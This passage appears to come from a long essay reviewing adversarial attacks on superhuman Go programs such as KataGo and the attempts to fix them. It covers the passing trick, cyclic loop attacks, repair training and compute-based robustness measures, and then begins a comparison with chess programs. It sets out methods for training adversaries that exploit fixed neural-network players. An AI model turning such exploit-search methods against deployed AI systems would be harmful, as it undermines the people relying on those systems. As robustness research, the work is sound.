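The search also had to change. In its search, KataGo uses its own network to predict both players' moves. If the adversary did the same, it would predict KataGo's moves as if KataGo were a beginner like itself. So at its own turns the adversary's search uses much the same formula as KataGo's, but at KataGo's turns it runs KataGo's network on the position and draws a move from the policy head. The attacker therefore needs a copy of KataGo to run, but doesn't need to see the network's weights.

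This shortcut predicts the moves of a KataGo that plays without search, so it underestimates one that does search. A more accurate version runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. An adversary using 600 visits against a KataGo using 4,096 would need around 2.5 million visits for each move. Wang and colleagues mostly used the shortcut.

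The adversary's network starts with random weights, so it would lose almost every game against the full KataGo and have little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it on a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. For their main attack, the adversary first played an early, small KataGo checkpoint without search. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later checkpoint, and it continued this way through eleven checkpoints. It then played the newest network with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits per move, and at nearly all of these stages it had to win three quarters of its games before moving on.

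The adversary's own network is small. One evaluation takes about a forty-eighth of the computation that KataGo's newest network needs.

### The passing trick

The first attack targeted the newest KataGo network without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

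A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The adversary secures one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the large area that KataGo surrounds. KataGo then passes without capturing those stones, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the scoring rules in use, an area that contains enemy stones doesn't count as territory, so KataGo scores nothing for most of its area and the adversary's corner is enough to win.

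In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6 percent of the time, and it won 98.8 percent, so KataGo's error can't be due to the size of its network. Wang and colleagues suspect that such positions are very different from the ones that came up in KataGo's self-play.

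KataGo also played opponents that follow a fixed script, and the results show how much training alone had improved its defenses. A checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through its training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random. The newest network was harder to beat. The best script, which plays random moves near the edge of the board, won 45 percent of its games as White, which gets bonus points for moving second. But the newest network still lost nearly every game to a trained adversary. Someone who had tested only with scripts would have seen the weakness shrink as KataGo trained, and might have expected more training to eliminate it.

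Search was a much better remedy. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent. An adversary that modelled KataGo's search accurately won 88 percent of games at 8 visits but only 8 percent at 16, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked. The first version of the paper reported a slower decline, with the adversary winning 54 percent at 64 visits and under 10 percent at 128. In both versions, the attack has largely failed by the number of visits at which Wang and colleagues estimate that superhuman play begins.

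The way the search works probably explains this. If KataGo's search tries a pass followed by the opponent's pass, it reaches a finished game, where the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. Searching two moves ahead is therefore enough to reveal the trap, however badly the network misjudges the position.

Wang and colleagues also stopped the attack with a simple rule that prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. Without search, the modified program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, and with 2,048 visits each, it won 461 of 1,000. But the rule created a new flaw. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones and the right move is to pass. A different adversary learned to set these up against the modified KataGo,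 which was not allowed to pass. That adversary lost to the original program.

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) objects that the passing trick depends on an unusual way of scoring. Human players normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo easily wins these games when they are scored that way. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under computer rules that it had trained on more than on any other single set, that its network receives the rules as an input, and that its options for human-style play were switched off.

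The games seem to show a real failure by a program of professional strength, but the failure is in deciding when to stop playing, and it doesn't show that KataGo misjudges the fight on the board. The finding did not hold at greater strength. The evidence for that has one gap, since the adversary in the revised paper trained only against KataGo without search. An adversary trained against KataGo with search might have kept the trick working as KataGo got stronger.

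### Adding meaningless stones

Lan and colleagues looked for misjudgements unrelated to passing. They took positions from game records and added one or two stones that did not affect the outcome, usually inside territory that already belonged to one side. They then searched for altered positions in which a program made a clearly losing move after choosing well in the original position.

This requires a judge that can distinguish losing moves from good ones. Lan and colleagues used a program with 800 visits. The same stones might mislead the judge, so they also gave it the best move from the original position as a hint. To keep the mistakes clear enough for people to check, they required that each added stone be worth no more than a pass.

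The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against networks without search. It also worked against KataGo with 50 visits. In a set of games that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself, 58 percent contained at least one position where adding two stones made KataGo play a losing move. Amateur players who examined the examples agreed in 90 percent of cases that the program's move was obviously worse. In one example, KataGo saved four of its own stones instead of killing a large white group. Its policy head had given the right move such a low probability that the search did not find it in 50 visits.

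Wang and colleagues call the altered positions unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the most recent moves as input, and in an altered position these suggest that KataGo has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could make it resign. This is a good reason not to count the result as a way of beating KataGo, but it matters less for the question of what the network has learned about Go, because a network of professional strength misjudged positions that amateurs could read.

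The experiment provides little evidence about much stronger play. Lan and colleagues describe 50 visits as enough for superhuman strength, based on another program, but Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 50 visits ranks among the top professionals. Lan and colleagues also found that more visits generally made the attack harder.

### A copy of AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, attacked a stronger victim, a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move. Their method closely resembles the one Wang and colleagues developed at about the same time. Their adversary can also train on a curriculum, which runs through 1, 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 visits.

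Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Against strategies that were close to an equilibrium but still flawed, their trained adversaries earned 94.9 to 99.9 percent of what a perfect opponent would have earned. This is evidence that such training can come close to the worst case, at least in games far smaller than Go.

Timbers and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero for Go whose value heads had been trained differently. One version beat the other in about 77 percent of their games, a lead of about 207 rating points. But when the researchers trained an adversary directly against each version at 800 visits, it won roughly 40 percent of its games against the stronger version and only 20 percent against the weaker one. The stronger version therefore appeared to be more exploitable, as with the poker programs.

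However, their next experiment casts some doubt on that comparison. With the curriculum, the adversary's results rose to about 90 percent, though Wang and colleagues read the chart as 90 percent against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent at 800 visits. On either reading, the direct attacks had found only part of the weakness, so the gap between 20 and 40 percent may reflect how easily the adversary got started against each version rather than how exploitable each one is.

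The victim program played at least as well as a strong professional, but estimates of its strength vary too widely for the experiment to show how well attacks work against programs much stronger than the best humans.

### The cyclic attack

Repeating the first attack produced one that did reach that level. Wang and colleagues kept the rule against early passing and trained a new adversary with the full curriculum. This adversary found a different weakness, unrelated to passing or to how the players count the score.

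The adversary first places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. It then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it, and KataGo usually loses so many stones that it can't recover. KataGo often has several chances to escape, for example by capturing some of the surrounding stones, but its network evaluates loops of this kind very inaccurately. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary needs a board of at least 12 by 12 points for this attack.

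The table gives its results against KataGo with the passing rule switched off again. The last column gives 95 percent Wilson intervals, a standard measure of how far off a win rate might be because the number of games was limited.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
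| 1 million visits | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–90% |
| 10 million visits | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–83% |

The adversary's win rate clearly falls as visits increase from 4,096 to one million. Between one million and ten million, the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. (An appendix gives 76.7 percent for ten million visits, which also lies within the interval.) Even at the low end of the interval for ten million visits, the adversary wins more than half its games.

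A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer and is 125 times as large as the one ELF OpenGo used against professionals. The number somewhat overstates KataGo's strength, because Wang and colleagues ran up to 1,024 parts of the search in parallel to finish the games in reasonable time, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. Still, KataGo at this setting should be far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

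KataGo's weakness to this adversary persisted at ten million visits, even though the adversary had no further training. Its curriculum had stopped at 131,072 visits, less than a seventieth as many, and its search still predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo weren't looking ahead.

Training this adversary took about 109 times as much computation as training the adversary that used the passing trick. Much of the increase came from running a victim that searches, since the number of training games rose only elevenfold, to about a million, which is less than 2 percent of the number in KataGo's own training.

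### How much does search help?

The adversary's falling win rate suggests that search protects KataGo to some extent, but Wang and colleagues point out other possible causes. As KataGo searches more, the adversary predicts its moves less accurately, and KataGo's play differs more from what the adversary trained against. KataGo might also form fewer loops without judging them any better.

They found signs that the adversary's poor predictions do matter. In five of the nine games it lost at a million visits, the adversary had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When they reran its search in those five positions with a better model of KataGo, it found the right move every time. In some cases, simulating KataGo with only 10 visits was enough. If the adversary had won all five games, it would have won 46 out of 50, or 92 percent. At least part of the apparent benefit of search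 to KataGo therefore came from the limitations of this particular adversary.

To test directly how well KataGo evaluates positions, Pelrine, the team's Go expert, took ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. When Wang and colleagues reran KataGo on these positions, it ranked a winning move first in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. This is good evidence that search helps KataGo evaluate loops more accurately, and not only avoid them.

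But those ten games came from an earlier version of the adversary, whose curriculum had stopped at 256 visits. The fully trained adversary sets deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 games against the lower-search KataGo. The longer the delay, the further KataGo must look ahead to see the danger. The passing trick couldn't be made deeper in this way, because the game ends as soon as both players have passed.

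Finally, Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move in all five. Because the positions came from lost games, this test doesn't measure how often KataGo would lose with a billion visits throughout, but it shows that the network's error can persist with about a hundred times as much search as programs normally use in computer tournaments. Unless hardware improves enormously, more search alone is unlikely to remove the error.

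### Other checkpoints, other programs and people

More search leaves KataGo's network unchanged, so the attacks at different visit counts all exploit the same learned judgement. Tests against KataGo's published checkpoints vary that judgement as well, and in these tests particular attacks often failed to carry over. Early in its training, the adversary could beat a very early checkpoint but did badly against later ones. The failure found in the weak network therefore did not carry over to the stronger ones in the same form, as the insufficient-capability explanation predicts.

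The reverse test fits that explanation less well. The finished adversary beat the newest network and did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but it did not do well against the very early one. If training gradually removed KataGo's weaknesses, an attack that beats the strongest network should also beat the weakest. Perhaps the cyclic attack works only against a reasonably good opponent. In one of Pelrine's games, he arranged the stones so that completing the loop was KataGo's best move, and a poor player might not have found it.

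Wang and colleagues conclude that each checkpoint has its own weaknesses. In their curriculum, the adversary could move on to the next checkpoint only after winning more than half its games against the current one. The same training run thus produced a successful attack on each of eleven networks, from a small beginner-level network to the strongest available, although an attack that beat one network often failed against a later one.

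Wang and colleagues also ran the finished adversary against two other superhuman programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). With so few wins, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 11 percent against Leela Zero and from 1.5 to 8 percent against ELF OpenGo. The rates were low partly because the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, and the other programs often played different ones.

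A human attacker could adjust to such replies, and did much better. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on the KGS server against the top-ranked bot, a version of KataGo unconnected to his team. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. He then beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each, and other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

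The adversary's 3.5 percent win rate against ELF OpenGo is therefore a poor measure of that program's vulnerability. The rate was low mainly because the adversary was built for a different opponent. Pelrine succeeded with an idea that works in many positions and against several programs, which also shows that the adversary had not merely found a freak sequence of moves that confuses one network.

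Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited either weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a practice partner and to analyse games since 2019. Years of ordinary use by strong players were not an adequate test for these weaknesses.

### What the experiments varied

The attacks cover three ways a Go program can become stronger: it can search more, train for longer, or come from a different team. The passing trick failed when the program searched even a little, but the cyclic attack worked from no search up to ten million visits, and several separately trained programs shared the weakness. This is strong evidence against the claim that a professional-level program loses to such tricks only because it isn't yet superhuman.

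But the three kinds of variation don't cover everything that "far stronger" could mean. More search improves KataGo's play by running the same network more often, and if the network is wrong about loops, most of those runs repeat the error. More self-play trains the network on more of the same kind of positions. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are all based on the AlphaZero design, so their shared weakness may come from that design rather than from something common to all strong players.

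A program could also become stronger in other ways, such as by training against a varied group of opponents, some built to find its flaws, as AlphaStar did. Wang and colleagues mention this approach and methods from poker that aim directly at an equilibrium, and acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their results can't show whether a program that reached KataGo's strength in one of these ways would have a comparable weakness.

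All the trained adversaries also had the advantage of a fixed victim. The cyclic adversary played about a million games against networks that never learned from their defeats. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because developers usually leave a system's network unchanged after release. A person who kept losing in the same way would soon become suspicious, and a system that learned as it played might also detect the pattern. Such a system could be much harder to exploit even if it were no stronger than KataGo in ordinary games.

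## Attempts to remove the weakness by further training

A developer who knows about a weakness can train the program on the positions it gets wrong. If KataGo loses to the cyclic attack only because its training is unfinished, this extra training should remove the weakness, and a new adversary should then find nothing comparable. To show that, the retrained program has to withstand an adversary trained specifically against it as well as beat the old one, because it may beat the old one only by having learned that opponent's habits.

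### KataGo's own repair

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's developer, set 0.08 percent of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo played on from these positions and learned from the results as usual. As online players found other arrangements of the loop, Wu added those, and Tseng and colleagues report that the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

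A comment that Tseng and colleagues attribute to Wu, posted on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, explains why he blamed a lack of data. He suggested that the network evaluates a group by passing information about its liberties (the empty points next to it) from point to point across the board. A simple method like this would work in more than 99.9 percent of cases, so training would do little to teach the network a better one. He was more than 70 percent confident that the main cause was the scarcity of examples where the method fails, combined with the network's convolutional design, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Two months into the new training, the network's evaluations of many cyclic positions had changed dramatically and were still improving.

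After several hundred million steps of the new training, KataGo could defeat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023, which had received five months of the new training. The retrained adversary won 47 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, compared with the original adversary's 97 percent against the unrepaired network.

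Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had undergone a full year of repair. One adversary, developed from the May version, won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. Unlike the original adversary, it formed nearly the same shape inside the loop every time. The researchers suspect that the repair had blocked many variants of the attack, leaving fewer that still worked.

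Researchers started another adversary from an early checkpoint of the original one, before it had learned the cyclic attack, hoping it would find a different attack. It won 91 percent of its games at 512 visits with a trick that doesn't involve a loop. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but Go's superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary has arranged the position so that one of its dead groups comes back to life when KataGo can't recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Giving up the two stones wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule.

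This "gift" attack worked less well against deeper search than the cyclic attacks did. But it shows that KataGo had serious weaknesses other than the cyclic one. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the flaw had probably gone unnoticed for some time.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May network. It learned to build a larger, oblong loop, and won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because the victim was by then searching so much that games took a lot of compute.

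The researchers estimate that KataGo received about 8,000 more days of V100 computing between the December and May networks, nearly all of it on ordinary self-play. The new adversary needed 293 days of training beyond the version it started from. At 65,536 visits, it won 35 percent of games against the December network and 56 percent against the May one. Because it had trained against the May network, the difference doesn't prove that KataGo had become easier to exploit, but the extra training clearly hadn't stopped this form of the attack.

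### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few games in a thousand, starting from positions that people happened to find, may be too little training to teach a network a general lesson about loops. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained the unrepaired network from 2022 much more heavily.

In each round, the victim played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that adversary stopped improving. The researchers then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it. They repeated this nine times, beginning with the original cyclic adversary.

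With 256 visits, the victim soon learned to beat each new adversary in more than 95 percent of games. It also kept beating the earlier ones, probably because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely reached 100 percent, even though these adversaries play so badly that amateurs can beat them. With almost no search, it stayed vulnerable throughout.

The ninth adversary tested the whole procedure because no victim had trained against it. It won 59 percent of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. All nine adversaries built loops, which differed mainly in their location, their size and the stones inside them. The network had to learn each variation largely from scratch, although these differences hardly matter to a person, who can almost always respond by capturing the small group inside the loop before losing the loop itself.

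The ninth adversary had trained against every intermediate version of the victim. A real attacker would probably have access only to the finished program, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions. One won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. It gets KataGo to build a large loop containing "bamboo joints", pairs of stones that are normally impossible to separate. When it threatens to split a joint, KataGo protects the joint and loses the entire loop. The other adversary, which passes on its first few moves, won 91 percent at 512 visits. But at 4,096 visits, the two adversaries won only 4 and 5 percent of games.

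Tseng and colleagues report that the bamboo-joint attack took less than 5 percent of the compute used to train the victim. That figure counts the compute spent on all the earlier adversaries as part of the victim's training. Without them, training the victim took about 22,000 V100 days, and the attack still took only a little over 6 percent of that.

The treatment also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the untreated 2022 network won 66 percent of its games against the final victim, a lead of about 115 rating points. Someone who holds the insufficient-capability explanation could therefore object that this weaker program's losses reveal little about a stronger one. The objection doesn't apply to KataGo's official networks, which kept getting stronger and still lost to new adversaries.

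### Changing the network

Every Go program known to be vulnerable at that point probably used a convolutional network, so the network design was an obvious possible cause. If a network that processes the board locally cannot easily recognise a large loop, more training might only change which positions it misjudges. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead. The transformer divides the board into patches of two by two points, and each layer can combine information from patches any distance apart. The program learned only from games against itself.

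The vision transformer won two of three games against professionals, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of the top human players with 32,768 visits. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes it as "just shy of superhuman" with that many visits.

Without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged loops even on 11-by-11 boards, so the size of a full board can't fully explain the difficulty. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments, a forum commenter who had earlier suspected that convolutions caused the weakness wrote "looks like I was wrong", but noted that the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different.

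The experiment shows that the weakness can occur without convolution. It is less informative about very strong programs, because the transformer received under 3 percent as much training as the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

A network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks has done better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) interleaved the two kinds of block in a network they call ResTNet. They trained a ten-block version and a purely convolutional network of the same depth on a million games between strong amateurs, then tested both against the original cyclic adversary. The games started from 24 openings with a loop already on the board, with 30 games from each. The convolutional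 network lost 70 percent of its games and ResTNet lost 24 percent. ResTNet was also better at predicting which player would own the stones in the loop.

But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet, and they leave other attacks to future work. The vision transformer shows why that matters. Its 2.5 percent losses to the same unmodified adversary would have looked like a nearly complete success if nobody had retrained the attacker. (The two figures aren't directly comparable, since ResTNet had to start with the loop already formed.)

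Ju and colleagues' results also complicate Tseng and colleagues' view that self-play is a likely cause. Neither of Ju and colleagues' 19×19 networks had learned from self-play, yet the convolutional one still lost most of its games from these openings. Human games rarely contain large loops either. The common factor may therefore be training data with very few such loops, which self-play is one way to produce.

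KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks give significantly stronger analysis from the same amount of search and misread fewer complicated fights. The notice reports no games against adversaries, and no one seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against the new networks, which appeared in 2026. The May 2024 network is apparently the latest official one to have faced a newly trained attacker, so it is an open question whether the current networks still have the weakness.

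### What the defences gained

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. Every attack that the developers or researchers trained against became much less effective, usually quickly. New attacks generally won less often than the original had, especially when KataGo searched deeply. *Beyond the Board* reports that finding them took more computation than finding attacks on an undefended KataGo.

Extra search helps a defended program against these attacks, but much less than it helps against a normal opponent. Tseng and colleagues compare the benefit of extra search against an adversary with its benefit against a fixed copy of the program itself. The Elo formula allows a rough version of this comparison. When the final victim of the nine rounds went from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, its score against the ninth adversary rose from 41 to 58 percent, a gain of about 120 rating points over four doublings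 of search, or 30 points per doubling. The May 2024 network gained about 37 points per doubling against the adversary with the larger loop. In ordinary play, the estimates that Wang and colleagues used for an older KataGo network imply roughly 150 points per doubling over a similar range.

Against the bamboo-joint adversary, by contrast, the victim gained around 270 points for each doubling of visits between 512 and 4,096. The extra search helped, probably because it reached far enough ahead to find the trap. A developer who had tested against only this adversary might conclude that more search solves the problem.

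The bamboo-joint attack might also have worked at high visits with more training. Its progress had stalled when the researchers stopped, but the original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. The ninth adversary trained against opponents using at most 512 visits and still won at 65,536, so some weakness did exist at high visits. Tseng and colleagues don't know why some attacks carry over to deep search and others fail. They suspect that the starting point and the sequence of opponents matter, but their own adversaries don't fit any simple rule.

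None of the defended programs met the researchers' aim of avoiding mistakes that humans can easily correct. In their test, a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game may hand some of the program's moves to an ordinary skilled player. The program fails if that player would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The defended programs all fail because an amateur can make the right defensive move against these attacks virtually every time. A human expert also carried out several of the attacks by hand.

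### What the cost of an attack would show

Win rates alone are not enough to determine whether training is removing the weakness, because an attacker can always use more computing, and could even train a better Go player than KataGo and beat it fairly. Tseng and colleagues therefore define a program's robustness as the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins at some chosen rate without using more computing per move than the program does. If the chosen rate is 50 percent, this can't exceed the computing used to train the program, since repeating that training would produce an equal opponent. Dividing the computing needed for the attack, A, by the computing used to train the program, D, therefore gives a ratio between 0 and 1.

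The insufficient-capability explanation predicts that A/D rises towards 1 as a program improves. At 1, an attacker would have no shortcut and would need as many resources to beat the program as to build its equal. If the ratio instead stays steady, each doubling of the program's training also doubles the resources an attacker needs. This would eventually stop an attacker with fixed resources, but if the ratio stayed at a tenth, for example, an attacker with a tenth of the developer's resources would always succeed. A falling ratio would mean that training adds playing strength faster than it adds protection. If A did not rise at all, even an attacker with fixed resources could keep up indefinitely.

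The table shows what Tseng and colleagues' figures imply for KataGo's official networks. Each adversary started from an earlier one, and the last column gives the additional training it needed, in V100 GPU-days.

| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Total attack compute as a share of KataGo's | Additional attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unrepaired | 97% | 10% | 2,223 (from scratch) |
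| May 2023 | 47% | 13% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 13% | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 9% | 293 |

KataGo's total training almost doubled over this period, and the ratio shows no clear trend. This is closest to the steady case and does not support the prediction that the ratio should rise. But four attacks are too few to establish a trend, and their win rates differed. Each figure is also only an upper limit on the training an attack needs, because somebody might find an attack that needs less. The December adversary, for instance, probably used more training than necessary, because it trained through a long series of opponents and may have settled on an unusually awkward form of the attack.

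The last column is less favourable to the defence. The total includes the compute needed to train an adversary from scratch, but a real attacker can start from an existing one. With that head start, the latest attack took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 V100 days, about 18 times the 282 V100 days spent training the victim. This comparison favours the defender, since defending against an attack takes relatively little compute once the attack is known. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

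The defender can train only against attacks that have been found, so it has to search for them too. The strategy works only if the attacks eventually run out, in which case each new one should have taken longer to find than the last. Training the adversary took 238 days of computing in the first round, 1,195 in the fourth, 304 in the sixth and 1,005 in the ninth. These figures don't settle whether attacks were running out, partly because the researchers ended some rounds early to save computing. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight never became very effective. The victims in those rounds might have been harder to attack, but the ninth adversary later beat them all, even when they used many visits per move.

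### Will enough training fix it?

Before most of these results were available, readers of the original attack were arguing about whether training would remove the weakness. In a 2023 online discussion, one commenter thought new training would almost certainly solve the problem. The commenter believed that large loops on the board were probably already known to be the cause, and so considered the attack "a curiosity at best".

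Another commenter accepted that nobody might ever find another weakness in a Go program once someone had fixed the loops, but thought this could be because few people have any reason to look. The commenter doubted that the optimist would offer thousand-to-one odds against someone finding a new weakness after 50 researcher-years of searching. The commenter also argued that anyone who thinks enough training will fix such failures should make a testable prediction about which systems will no longer have them and when. In 2015, many people would have predicted that attacks like those on image classifiers would not work on a vastly superhuman Go program.

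The later experiments support the demand for predictions. Training on loops did not remove the weakness to loops in the 17 months between the start of Wu's repair and the May 2024 network. The gift attack showed that a small team could find a different kind of weakness with far less than 50 researcher-years of work. An optimist could still be right that KataGo needed more examples or a better network, but no result could count against that claim unless the optimist says how many examples or which network.

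People who think these weaknesses are inherent in deep learning should also be able to name a result that would change their minds. One reasonable test would be to give several independent teams the current KataGo network, all the known adversaries as starting points, and 10 percent as much computing as was used to train the network. If no team could win more than a few percent of games at 4,096 visits, the case for an inherent weakness would be much weaker, at least for Go.

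Wu's view seems to lie between the two sides. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview given after these repairs had begun, he says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers this an unsolved research problem. Part of his explanation is that rules of thumb for ordinary groups fail on loops. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses, and a group with two real eyes is safe from capture. One such rule is that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four diagonal points, but a group that forms a loop can survive with two eyes that look false by this rule.

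More examples can correct many such errors, but Wu points out that the number of combinations is enormous. Even a simple race between two groups to capture each other depends on how many liberties each has, which ones they share, the sizes of their eyes and whether there is a ko (a repeated capture) to fight over. Three or four groups may also be involved. He expects some combination with a large enough loop will still defeat a network that handles most cases well. People, by contrast, usually need only a few examples to grasp the idea.

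If he is right, KataGo lacks a way to learn the general rule from the examples it already gets. Tseng and colleagues likewise identify efficient generalisation of defences as one of two main gaps, and diversity of training as the other. To make training more diverse, they suggest generating attacks faster and training a program against a varied population of opponents. They also suggest letting a program keep learning while an attacker is still practising against it.

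## Chess programs before and after they passed human strength

Chess programs overtook the best human players between the late 1980s and 2006. By then, players and researchers had spent decades describing how the programs failed and what made them stronger, so we can check those claims against what happened later. This evidence is less controlled than that from the Go experiments, in which researchers chose the strength of the program being attacked, but it covers a much longer period and a wider range of program designs.

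### How the crossing happened

In 1988 Deep Thought became the first program to beat a grandmaster in a tournament when it defeated Bent Larsen. The following year, world champion Garry Kasparov won both games of a match against it. In the Harvard Cup, a series of contests between people and programs, the humans took 84 percent of the points in 1989 and 65 percent in 1995. The larger Aegon tournaments in The Hague included local players as well as masters and grandmasters. Humans and programs tied there in 1994, and the programs came out ahead in each of the next three years.

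| Year | Player | Program | Score (player–program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Kasparov | Deep Thought | 2–0 |
| 1996 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
| 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

Kasparov's 1997 loss to Deep Blue, usually taken as the point when programs passed human strength, was one narrow result under conditions that favoured the machine. IBM's team could study hundreds of his games and adjust Deep Blue between rounds, while he had no access to its recent games. The next three matches in the table, against programs running on commercially available computers, were all drawn. Programs then beat teams of strong grandmasters by 8½–3½ in 2004 and 8–4 in 2005. At the 2005 event Ruslan Ponomariov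 beat Fritz, the last known win by a person against a top program under normal tournament conditions.

### The horizon effect

Most chess programs of this period looked ahead a limited number of plies (a ply is one move by one side). At the end of each line they applied an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by features such as material, king safety and pawn structure. They worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would pick its best move. Alpha–beta pruning let them skip lines that could not affect the choice.

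The program relies on the formula at the end of the line and ignores whatever comes next, which causes the horizon effect. If it looks 10 plies ahead and the opponent's attack breaks through after 14, the attack doesn't affect its choice unless the formula happens to penalise the early signs.

It can also make a program give up material for nothing. Suppose a program that searches 10 plies has a trapped bishop, which the opponent will capture on ply 10. If the program first gives up a pawn in a way that forces a reply, the capture moves to ply 12, beyond the search depth. The search now shows the loss of a pawn instead of a bishop, so the program gives up the pawn and then loses the bishop anyway.

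Players developed "anti-computer" tactics to take advantage of this. They built up long-term advantages slowly and avoided exchanging pieces, because a crowded board gives the program more moves to consider, so it can't search as far ahead. Short traps didn't work because the program's search found them.

Faster computers extend the search horizon only gradually. If each additional ply multiplies the number of positions by b, a computer s times as fast can search log s / log b plies deeper in the same time. If b is 6, which is roughly the best that alpha–beta pruning achieves in a typical chess position, a tenfold increase in speed adds about 1.3 plies.

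### Kramnik against Deep Fritz, 2002

Vladimir Kramnik, who had succeeded Kasparov as world champion, played eight games against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. The programmers froze the code beforehand and gave him a copy to practise against for several months. If a game went beyond 56 moves, he could adjourn it and analyse it overnight with the program. The adversaries that later beat KataGo also had the advantage of practising against a fixed opponent.

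The first game, a draw, contained the kind of weakness he was looking for. ChessBase's annotated record of the game, *(1) Deep Fritz (2741)*, notes that Fritz's pawn on e5 stood on the same colour as its only bishop, which left the bishop with no prospects on either side of the board. Such a bishop may never come under attack, and its uselessness may do no harm for 30 moves, so a search of ordinary depth does not detect the problem.

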